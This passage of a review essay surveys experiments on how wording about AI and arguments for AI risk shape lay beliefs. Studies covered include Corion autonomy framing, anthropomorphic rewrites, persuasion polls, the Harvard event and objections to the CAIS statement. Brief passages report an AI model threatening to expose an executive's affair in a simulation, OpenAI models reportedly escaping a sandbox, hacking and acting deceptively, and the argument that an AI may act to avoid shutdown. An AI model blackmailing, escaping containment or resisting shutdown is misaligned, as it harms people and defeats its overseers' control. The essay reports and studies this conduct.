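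- Someone with the black-box picture who accepts the claim about an internal feature should become less sure that nobody can explain AI. If they accept it and remain just as sure, the picture isn't guiding what they believe.

A stronger test would randomly assign people to different pictures of AI, perhaps using short videos like those Chen and colleagues used, and then give everyone the same claim from the same source. If the videos changed people's picture of AI but not their belief in the claim, the picture would probably be a by-product of attitudes or trust.

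## Does describing AI as an agent make warnings more believable?

Warnings about advanced AI usually describe it as an agent that has goals, makes plans and might resist control. Critics of describing AI in human terms think it misleads people about what AI is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks, suggests that describing AI as an agent may affect both how much individuals trust it and whom institutions hold responsible for it. If wording matters that much, a warning should be more convincing when it describes AI as though it were a person.

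Two sets of experiments come close to testing this. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports that people thought AI somewhat more harmful after reading about a system that acted on its own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no effect from rewriting articles about AI in more human-like language. These results need not conflict, because the first experiments changed what the system could do, whereas the second tried to change only the words.

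### An assistant that switches itself on

Pauketat and colleagues invented an assistant called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, 254 US adults read seven statements about Corion and a short example. Half read that Corion was autonomous, could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of everyone else. In their example, a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, and Corion switched itself on, gave up its calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the other version, the breeze had no effect, and Corion stayed off until somebody turned it on for a new calculation.

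Everyone then read the same account of Corion's working day, in which the boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Participants rated Corion's capacities and answered questions about AI in general. The researchers measured perceived harm as average agreement (from 1 to 7) with three statements, such as that robots and AIs may harm future generations. They measured support for bans the same way, with statements about banning advanced AI developments.

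The description worked as intended. People who read about the autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the other group. Their perceived harm from AI was also about half a point higher, a gap of 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher harm rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The description did not reliably change support for bans.

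Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 256 new participants but varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and the other felt nothing. Sentience raised perceived harm (*d* = 0.32) and support for bans (*d* = 0.30). However, people also rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy, although the description covered only sensing and feeling. The feelings themselves might have worried people, or the independence they assumed would come with them.

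To separate the two, Experiment 3 varied both capacities, so each of its 741 participants was told that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 did the same with 1,451 people but left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they clashed with people's existing ideas. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Those for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate, converted from the published *F* statistics using *d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*).

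| Experiment | Autonomy and perceived harm | Autonomy and support for bans | Sentience and perceived harm | Sentience and support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254 people) | +0.28 | No clear effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 (256 people) | Not varied | Not varied | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 (741 people) | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 (1,451 people) | +0.11 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

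Autonomy raised perceived harm every time, although the effect was smallest in the largest experiment, where it was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). Sentience no longer affected perceived harm once participants also knew whether Corion was autonomous. The simplest explanation is that people in Experiment 2 assumed a machine with feelings would also act for itself, and that its autonomy was what worried them. An exploratory analysis in Experiment 4 supports this explanation. Pauketat and colleagues also suggest that changes in news coverage of AI could explain the difference, since they ran Experiment 3 after the release of ChatGPT.

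Some people told Dreksler and colleagues that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous. Some of them may also have been imagining a machine that acts for itself.

Pauketat and colleagues also combined 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. Sentience had a larger average effect than autonomy across seven outcomes (0.90 against 0.70), but five of those outcomes concern Corion's mind or how people should treat AI. Autonomy had the larger effect on how dangerous AI seemed.

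### The same articles in different words

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science. The final sample of 815 excluded those who did poorly on a reading test. Most participants read three articles explaining either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set ran to seven or eight pages and came in two versions, one that described the system in more human terms and one that was plainer. To make the plain version, the researchers chose less human verbs, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, or described the system as a tool that people use instead of an agent. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which became "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version.

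Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Some questions were about loss of human control, including whether, once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". These questions were the closest either team came to measuring belief in a specific safety argument. Others asked who was to blame for harms, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

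Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For loss of control, with both technologies pooled, the Bayes factor was 7.1 in favour of no effect of wording. Someone who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now put the odds of no effect at 7.1 to 1, a probability of 88%. For confidence in safety testing, the Bayes factor was 8.0, also in favour of no effect. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of more than 3, the usual threshold for moderate evidence. It was inconclusive for the other.

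The result for loss of control was also inconclusive when the researchers considered only the articles about language models. The Bayes factor was 1.9 in favour of no effect, which would raise a person's confidence that there is no effect from 50% to only 66%.

"No effect" can win by different margins depending on what it is competing against. Hou and colleagues assumed that, if wording matters, its effect follows a bell curve centred on zero. They set the standard deviation of this curve, τ, at one-eighth of the width of the answer scale, which is 0.5 points for a five-point question. If the observed difference is *x*, with standard error *s*, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is roughly

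√(1 + τ²/*s*²) × *e*^(−*k*), where *k* = (*x*²/2*s*²) × τ²/(τ² + *s*²).

The square root grows when the expected effects are large compared with the standard error, which favours "no effect". The exponential shrinks as the observed difference grows, which counts against "no effect". For loss of control in the language model articles, *x* was 0.12 points and the published *p*-value implies an *s* of about 0.077. The formula then gives about 2.0, close to the 1.9 that Hou and colleagues report. Their result fell to 1.1 when they halved τ and rose to 2.8 when they increased it by half, so none of these choices would settle the question.

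### Articles about the dangers of AI

A separate group of 97 people read three texts about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

This packet did change people's views. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 37, which would take someone from 50% to 97% confident that a change had occurred. Confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in all four of the other groups, so the danger packet seems to have lowered it by about half a point compared with the other articles. This comparison matters because the questions about testing were different before and after, which might have affected the answers. People's opinion of AI's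 effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a question that was the same both times.

Hou and colleagues found no conclusive change in views on loss of control among readers of the danger packet. But their test compared answers before and after reading, and the statements people judged afterwards, such as that nobody will be able to switch AI off, were much harder to agree with than the earlier ones, such as that AI can influence opinions. Average agreement fell in every group, so comparing the groups with each other is more useful.

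| Articles | Wording | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Human-like | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models | Plain | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems | Human-like | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems | Plain | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | Unedited | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell least among people who had read about dangers. Relative to their starting views, readers of neutral articles about language models ended up about 0.37 points more inclined to believe in loss of control than readers of neutral articles about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, but their other results imply a standard error of about 0.06, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By comparison, the pooled effect of human-like wording was 0.03 points.

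The language model articles included much that could make readers worry about control, such as researchers admitting that their models surprise them, while the articles on recommendation systems were about films and shopping. So belief in loss of control seems to have depended on the article's topic, and hardly at all on whether it described AI with verbs normally used for people.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

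The two teams disagree partly because they used different standards for what counts as an effect. Pauketat and colleagues used significance tests, which can detect very small differences in large samples. Their autonomy effect was about 8% of the width of the answer scale in Experiment 1 and about 3% in Experiment 4. Hou and colleagues treated 12.5% of the scale as a small but meaningful effect. Their pooled estimate for loss of control is also compatible with an effect of up to about 3.5% of the scale, so they could have missed one as small as the effect in Experiment 4.

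If we apply the Bayes factor formula to Pauketat's results, with the same rule for τ, the evidence favors the claim that autonomy raises perceived harm by about 3 to 1 in Experiment 1 and 26 to 1 in Experiment 3, but is about even in Experiment 4. This assumes that people's answers varied as much in the later experiments as in the first. Together, the three experiments provide good evidence for a real but small effect.

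The larger difference is in what participants learned. A machine that can turn itself on and drop its assigned task is harder to control than one that can't, so readers who became more worried were responding to information about what the machine could do. Hou and colleagues, however, gave both groups nearly the same information. Someone who reads that a model "figured out" addition can take the phrase as a figure of speech and learn nothing new about what the model might do.

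It's also unclear whether the human-like wording changed anyone's picture of AI. Pauketat and colleagues checked that their descriptions altered perceived autonomy, but Hou and colleagues did not ask participants how much of a mind they thought AI had. The closest Hou and colleagues came was asking participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. They found weak evidence that reading human-like articles did not lead people to use more human-like language themselves. Even Chen's video presenting language models as companions with intentions had only a small effect on how much of a mind people saw in them, and changing a few hundred verbs may have less. If so, Hou and colleagues showed that this kind of wording has little effect on what people believe, but not that people's picture of AI has little effect on their beliefs.

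Wording is difficult to separate from content in practice. One of the language model articles mentioned an OpenAI team working on how to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue", while the plain version said the team was researching ways to ensure "predictable and reliable outcomes". The edit removed a warning as well as a metaphor. If anything, the warning should have made the human-like version more alarming, and it could account for some of the 0.12-point difference in the one loss-of-control comparison that remained unresolved.

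The problem would be worse with a text meant to warn. Hou and colleagues chose neutral articles for rewriting and left the human-like language in the danger packet, so they can't say whether the packet would have worked as well without it. A matched version would be hard to write because the safety argument about shutdown claims that a system will act to keep itself running. An editor could replace "it wants to stay on" with "its training favours actions that keep it running" and preserve the argument. But removing the idea that the system selects actions to reach a goal would remove the argument's main premise.

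### Trust in products and blame for accidents

Two experiments on outcomes other than belief in warnings show that wording can matter in particular cases. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two personal assistants or two legal advisers. They randomly described one product in each pair in human-like terms and the other in technical terms. Participants chose which product they would trust more for themselves or which would give its users better output. On both questions, they chose the product described in human-like terms 51% of the time, not reliably different from half.

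Some products were exceptions. People tended to prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants, whether Inie and colleagues described the assistants as thinking or as acting. Participants in one study leaned towards the technical descriptions for a pair of drones. With so many products and questions, some of these differences probably arose by chance. Participants who explained their choices mostly wrote about what could go wrong, and one said they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Because participants had to choose one product, their choices didn't show how little some of them trusted either.

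Technical wording also caused misunderstandings. One participant preferred a legal adviser because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the researchers had just called its neural networks "weighted networks". Another thought that an email assistant based on "automatic pattern matching" wasn't AI, and was glad. Writers who describe AI in plainer terms to avoid misleading the public may therefore lead some readers to think they mean a different, safer technology.

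Blame may be more sensitive to grammar. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous cure for the common cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other, the company had designed a tool that generated the recommendation. Average blame for the AI was almost identical (50 and 49 out of 100). However, in a statistical model that included students' experience with AI, those with little experience blamed it more when the text described it as an agent, while more experienced students did not.

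Petersen and Almor suggest that people without a firm picture of AI adopt the one the wording implies. That would fit Rapp's interviews, in which novices thought a malfunctioning chatbot was acting of its own accord. If so, an average over all readers could hide an effect on the least experienced. But their evidence is thin, because the sample was small, the result was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.032), and half of the students rated their own experience at 10 out of 100 or lower. With a much larger sample, Hou and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 7.3 against any effect of wording on how responsible people thought AI was for harms, but they did not report results separately for people with little experience.

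An earlier experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found a clearer effect. It presented an AI either as an artist in its own right or as a tool used by a human artist, and participants held the AI more responsible when it was presented as an artist. As with Corion, the two versions gave people different information about who had done what.

### From feeling threatened to supporting a ban

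A person can feel that AI is threatening without believing any particular argument about it. Someone worried about losing their job could agree with Pauketat's statements about harm, and so could someone who expects AI to escape human control. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used very similar statements in a nationally representative survey of 1,099 US adults in 2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 5.1 for the statement that AI may harm future generations and 3.9, slightly below the midpoint, for the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Bullock and colleagues averaged these answers with two others into one score for perceived risk. The score is a reasonable measure of general worry, but a high score doesn't show that someone accepts the argument that AI is likely to cause extinction.

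*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), an experiment with 1,256 people, found that making a financial chatbot seem more human led people to see less risk in following its investment advice, because they trusted it more. This is a much narrower kind of risk than AI harming humanity.

In the 2023 survey, people who perceived more risk from AI tended to support restrictions more strongly. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing down AI and 0.59 more for banning advanced AI, after controlling for trust, demographics and exposure to AI. However, Pauketat and colleagues made AI seem more harmful by describing an autonomous assistant, and this did not reliably increase support for bans.

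These findings can be reconciled because the descriptions changed perceived harm too little to show whether larger changes would affect policy views. In Experiment 1, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51. If perceived harm causes support for bans and accounts for the whole correlation, a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm should raise support for bans by about 0.14 (0.28 × 0.51). The observed rise was 0.12, but the margin of error was about 0.25 either way, too large to distinguish that rise from zero. In Experiment 4, the expected rise was about 0.06 and the margin of error was about 0.10.

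A general dislike of AI could equally explain the correlation. People who dislike AI may agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it, without having inferred one from the other. Bullock and colleagues say they cannot test what causes what with their data.

Describing Corion as sentient raised support for bans in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and left it unchanged in Experiment 4. Some of this variation may be noise. But these descriptions also tended to make people more concerned about how humans treat AI, and all participants had just read about Corion being blamed and working late. Sympathy might have made some of them less willing to ban machines like it, though Pauketat and colleagues did not test this.

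Trust in institutions matters too. In the 2023 survey, respondents who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing and banning AI, even at the same level of perceived risk. Those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing it down.

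## Which arguments for AI risk convince lay audiences, and what do they object?

In Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read the danger packet lost some confidence in safety testing, but the packet contained three very different texts, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Other groups have tried to find out which arguments convince people. Most of them want the public to worry more about AI, and some wrote the arguments they tested. Their results can still be informative, and a few were awkward for the groups themselves, but the results depend heavily on how each group asked its questions.

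### One argument at a time

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll by two people who had written up arguments for AI risk on the AI Impacts wiki. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each participant then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

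In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. Estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the texts had no effect and everyone who changed their estimate was equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as this one (roughly 100 people to 75) would still occur about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore weak evidence that a short argument raises people's estimates, and better evidence that any increase is small.

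The pollsters initially listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw these, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. People who hear a warning about AI in ordinary life often hear objections too, so tests that present arguments without objections may overstate how much warnings persuade people.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, than people who typed a number or clicked on a range, probably because it is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice. People who clicked on ranges gave substantially lower initial estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. A difference of one or two percentage points between surveys could easily come from the answer format.

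The pollsters introduced one of the eleven texts, a decoy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music. Either way, a high "compelling" rating is poor evidence that a text convinced anyone of a danger.

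The arguments that raised estimates of AI risk most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as through catastrophic tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new and dangerous agent, such as a "second species", came next. This order could be mostly noise, because each text had only about 45 readers, of whom about 16 changed their estimate. If it is real, it may be because people resist arguments that require them to see a mind in a machine, but can worry about a dangerous tool however they picture AI.

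Other tests that asked differently found much larger effects. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts, then asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. 79% said they were more concerned. Wilson argues for building a mass movement on AI safety, and 20 of the 100 readers were friends and family. The test had no comparison text, and the form had three answers for being more concerned but only one for being less concerned. Asking people whether a text has changed their mind also encourages them to say yes, whereas AI Impacts compared two separate answers.

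Of the four texts in Wilson's test, a story about gradually losing control of AI did best and an explanation of why an AI might pursue harmful goals without malice did worst, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.179 for concern).

*Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes an earlier test of media items on 500 people. The test compared people's estimates of extinction risk before and after they saw an item, and counted the item as effective for anyone whose estimate rose at all. By that standard, the arguments in AI Impacts' main round were effective for 20% of readers, and the 15% whose estimates fell would count as unaffected.

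### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal appeal seems to be more persuasive. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, everyone will most likely die. On March 11, 2026, Soares presented this argument at a public event at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions.

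*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed surveys both before and after. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median rose by only one range, from 50% to 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

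The effect depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 relative newcomers moved up by an average of about 20 points (12 / 0.6), or one range in the middle of the scale. The "experts" rated their own expertise, and only two of them moved, so we can conclude very little from their row.

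Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between familiarity and people's estimates before the event. This counts against one explanation for the pattern, that people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account, because they should then have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were already unusually worried, or perhaps the effect of a good talk wears off. A survey a few months later could have tested the second possibility.

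There are other reasons for caution. The audience chose to come to an event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. They were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone could give a high estimate and still expect governments to step in. The speaker, whose book the event was about, also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. The study shows that a receptive audience can change its views a fair amount in an hour, but it doesn't show which part of the event caused the change.

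### What people would act on

Campaigners often care more about what people will do than about what they believe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

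Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as "a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety". They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But the result supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms and hoping that the resulting laws also reduce catastrophic risks.

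This test measured whether messages mobilise people, not whether they convince them. Someone who doubts that AI will take many jobs might still sign a petition about jobs because a relative is out of work. The method also produces only a ranking, so one theme would have come last even if participants had believed all 18 messages, or none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so people can be worried about a risk and still have little enthusiasm for acting on a message about it.

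The test has a weakness even as a measure of action, because nobody had to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political issue, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of extinction messages to people's tendencies to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people think about AI. Extinction may also sound absurd to many people because of how they picture AI, but the researchers did not ask participants how they thought AI worked.

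Researchers who are not campaigning on the issue have found a similar ranking of concerns. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that most people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a future in which it threatens humanity.

Some people object to this kind of testing altogether. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng writes that he respects sincere fears of extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. Ng has interests of his own, since he teaches AI and invests in it, but he identifies a real problem with treating such tests as evidence about arguments, because a message can score well without being a good reason for the campaigner's conclusion.

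### Expert warnings and a real incident

The argument that prominent experts are worried, which campaigners often use first, was the least effective one in the AI Impacts poll. However, the text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts assign to extinction, and a reader of the post suggested that this figure lowered people's answers. Someone whose own estimate was 11% would have reason to worry less after reading that experts say 5%.

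The same appeal did better in Wilson's pilot, where it came second of the four texts. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligent AI, relies on it when briefing British politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recommends showing politicians the list of scientists and chief executives who signed a 2023 statement on extinction before explaining anything else. García Martínez notes that lobbyists who merely assert the risk have to prove it without any authority of their own.

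Lay audiences may care more about who an expert is than about their expertise. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions, to test messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

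For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer struck people as implausible. This is apparently the same incident mentioned by Fortune (2026), which reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox.

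An incident could plausibly persuade people whom a warning had not. Those who think a machine can't act against its makers' wishes can dismiss a warning as speculation or a sales pitch, but they have to explain an incident somehow. Someone with the rule picture could still blame a careless engineer for allowing it, much as experienced users in Rapp's interviews blamed an error when ChatGPT produced nonsense.

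The evidence is thin. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, the dial scores or who paid for the work. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, any of which could have helped. It added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A campaign could therefore win support for safety laws from people who reject the safety argument.

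### Why people rejected the extinction statement

Reactions to a script show that people resist an argument, but seldom show why. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people directly for their reasons, using the statement that García Martínez shows to politicians. The Center for AI Safety had published it that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It also compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed.

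Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses comments from 342 people who disagreed with the statement, out of 1,101 recruited through Prolific. Two researchers sorted the comments into themes, and a comment could fit more than one. The last column of the table is an interpretation; Rethink Priorities did not ask people how they thought AI worked.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Example | Picture it seems to presuppose |
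|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" | None in particular |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" | None in particular |
| Not yet | 21.6% | "currently it's just taking information and rewriting it" | Lookup, in this example |
| Control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" | Rule |
| Benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" | None in particular |
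| Not capable | 5.0% | "they don't experience actual emotion" | Only a machine with feelings would be dangerous |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" | None in particular |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI could not do it "without a physical body" | None of the five |

Most of these objections have little to do with how AI works. At most 14% of the people who disagreed, or about 50 people, said that AI would stay under control, couldn't do harm or lacked a body. Someone who raises the most common objection can still believe that AI might cause extinction, but think climate change is more urgent. The statement compared AI with other threats, which made this objection an obvious reply. Younger people raised it more often than older people (43.3% compared with 27.8%).

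The comments about control fit the rule picture well. One person thought that AI, being man-made, "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways". Another argued that companies can clearly control exactly what AI does, because they have filtered out illegal and sexual content. This commenter took a safeguard against certain outputs as proof of control over the whole system, which resembles the removable-filter idea that Lin criticises.

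A third person, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why a computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". This objection is harder to match to one picture of AI. It fits the rule and lookup pictures, in which a machine has no reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch. But someone with the intentional picture could raise it too, since people have intentions and can still be locked up. The objection mainly assumes that the AI runs on one machine and that somebody will notice the danger in time.

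The objection about emotions comes from people who deny that AI has a mind but seem to agree that only a mind would be dangerous. One wrote that without real emotion, AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over. García Martínez reports that some politicians similarly think a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. In the terms of Gray's study, these people assume that a dangerous AI must have Experience, but the safety argument requires only Agency.

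Other objections are about people and institutions, and explaining neural networks would not answer them. One British politician told ControlAI that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it: "That is what boards are for!"

Rethink Priorities warns that stated reasons may be rationalisations. A person may dislike the extinction statement for some other reason and write down the first objection that comes to mind, or may have several reasons, so that answering one wouldn't change their mind. We also can't tell whether people who disagreed were more likely than those who agreed to think that programmers write rules for AI, because the researchers didn't formally analyse the comments of those who agreed. A third of Searchlight's respondents thought this, and many people who think this may accept the statement because they fear what a reckless programmer would write.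 The "not yet" comments have also aged. They date from 2023, when one person cited Siri's poor dictation as evidence that the danger was far off.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares try to answer the objection "it only does what it is programmed to do" in the second chapter of their book, "Grown, Not Crafted". The *Resources for Chapter 2* section of the book's website describes AIs as "unlike traditional handcrafted software" and sets out to explain why they are not "just another machine". The political scientist Yascha Mounk, interviewing Soares, called this idea one of the book's key premises.

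One argument for AI risk addresses the belief that AI follows rules written by programmers. In traditional software, unwanted behaviour usually comes from a mistake in the code that somebody can find and correct. Nobody writes a language model's weights, so the model can misbehave without any such mistake.

Learning that AI is grown rather than designed removes a reason for feeling safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. Farmers grow wheat without having designed it, and the wheat doesn't threaten them. A reader who found the chapter entirely convincing could still reject all three of the further claims needed to conclude that everyone dies: that training can give an AI lasting goals its makers didn't intend, that such an AI could become powerful enough to defeat them, and that they would fail to correct it in time.

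As a teaching tool, the phrase has an advantage over the single corrections that failed with Kempton's valve theorists, because it gives people a replacement theory they already know how to use. Anyone who has raised a puppy has shaped behaviour without writing it. But things that grow are usually alive, so the comparison may lead some people to swap the rule picture for the intentional one. Others may conclude that nobody understands AI at all, especially as campaigners often present that idea alongside the phrase. García Martínez recommends the variant "AI is grown, not built" as a line politicians can remember and repeat, and explains it partly by calling AI systems "black boxes".

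ControlAI's experience suggests that many people don't know that no engineer programs an AI to deceive its users or resist shutdown. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that British politicians were "very surprised" to learn this. By May 2025, one in three of those briefed had publicly backed the group's campaign. But the briefings also included famous signatories, opinion polls and newspaper articles, and there was no comparison group. Politicians may also have joined because colleagues had, and García Martínez reports that support spread more easily once 40 or 50 had signed.

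No published experiment appears to have tested "grown, not crafted" on its own. The Harvard event presented the book's case as a whole. Chen's three videos all contained the same explanation of how models learn from data, so comparing them can't show that explanation's effect. The closest test is AI Impacts' argument about "black boxes", which was among the least effective at raising estimates, though only about 45 people read it. That argument also makes a different point, that AI is hard to understand, which could be true even if someone had written every line.

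A proper test would first ask people how AI learns, as Searchlight did, then show half of them the "grown" argument and ask everyone the same question again, along with one about losing control. If the argument works as intended, it should raise concern most among people who first said that AI follows rules written by programmers. If they give up that belief but remain just as sure that somebody can switch the AI off, the belief probably wasn't what had reassured them.

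## Do explanations of a model's inner workings help lay people judge it?

Researchers increasingly offer explanations of why AI systems, which campaigners often call black boxes, do what they do. A good explanation should help people tell when a system is right or wrong and predict how it will behave in a new situation. In experiments, explanations have often made people feel better informed, but they have improved people's judgement of the AI much less consistently.

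### What researchers offer as explanations

One kind of explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered most. A popular method called SHAP splits a single prediction into contributions that add up:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of factor 1 + contribution of factor 2 + ...

Suppose the average loan applicant has a 60% chance of approval. If one applicant's income adds 15 percentage points and their debts subtract 25, their chance is 50%. This breakdown explains one decision, but the next applicant can't use it to work out how a higher income would change their own chance.

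Another kind of explanation describes what happens inside the model. A neural network contains many simple units, called neurons, that each produce a number. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's output changes.

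Many chatbots also write out a series of steps before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning without special tools, so it is probably the explanation lay people see most often.

### Experts disagree about neurons

For years, most researchers thought single neurons were too confusing to study. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts into features, and studied those instead.

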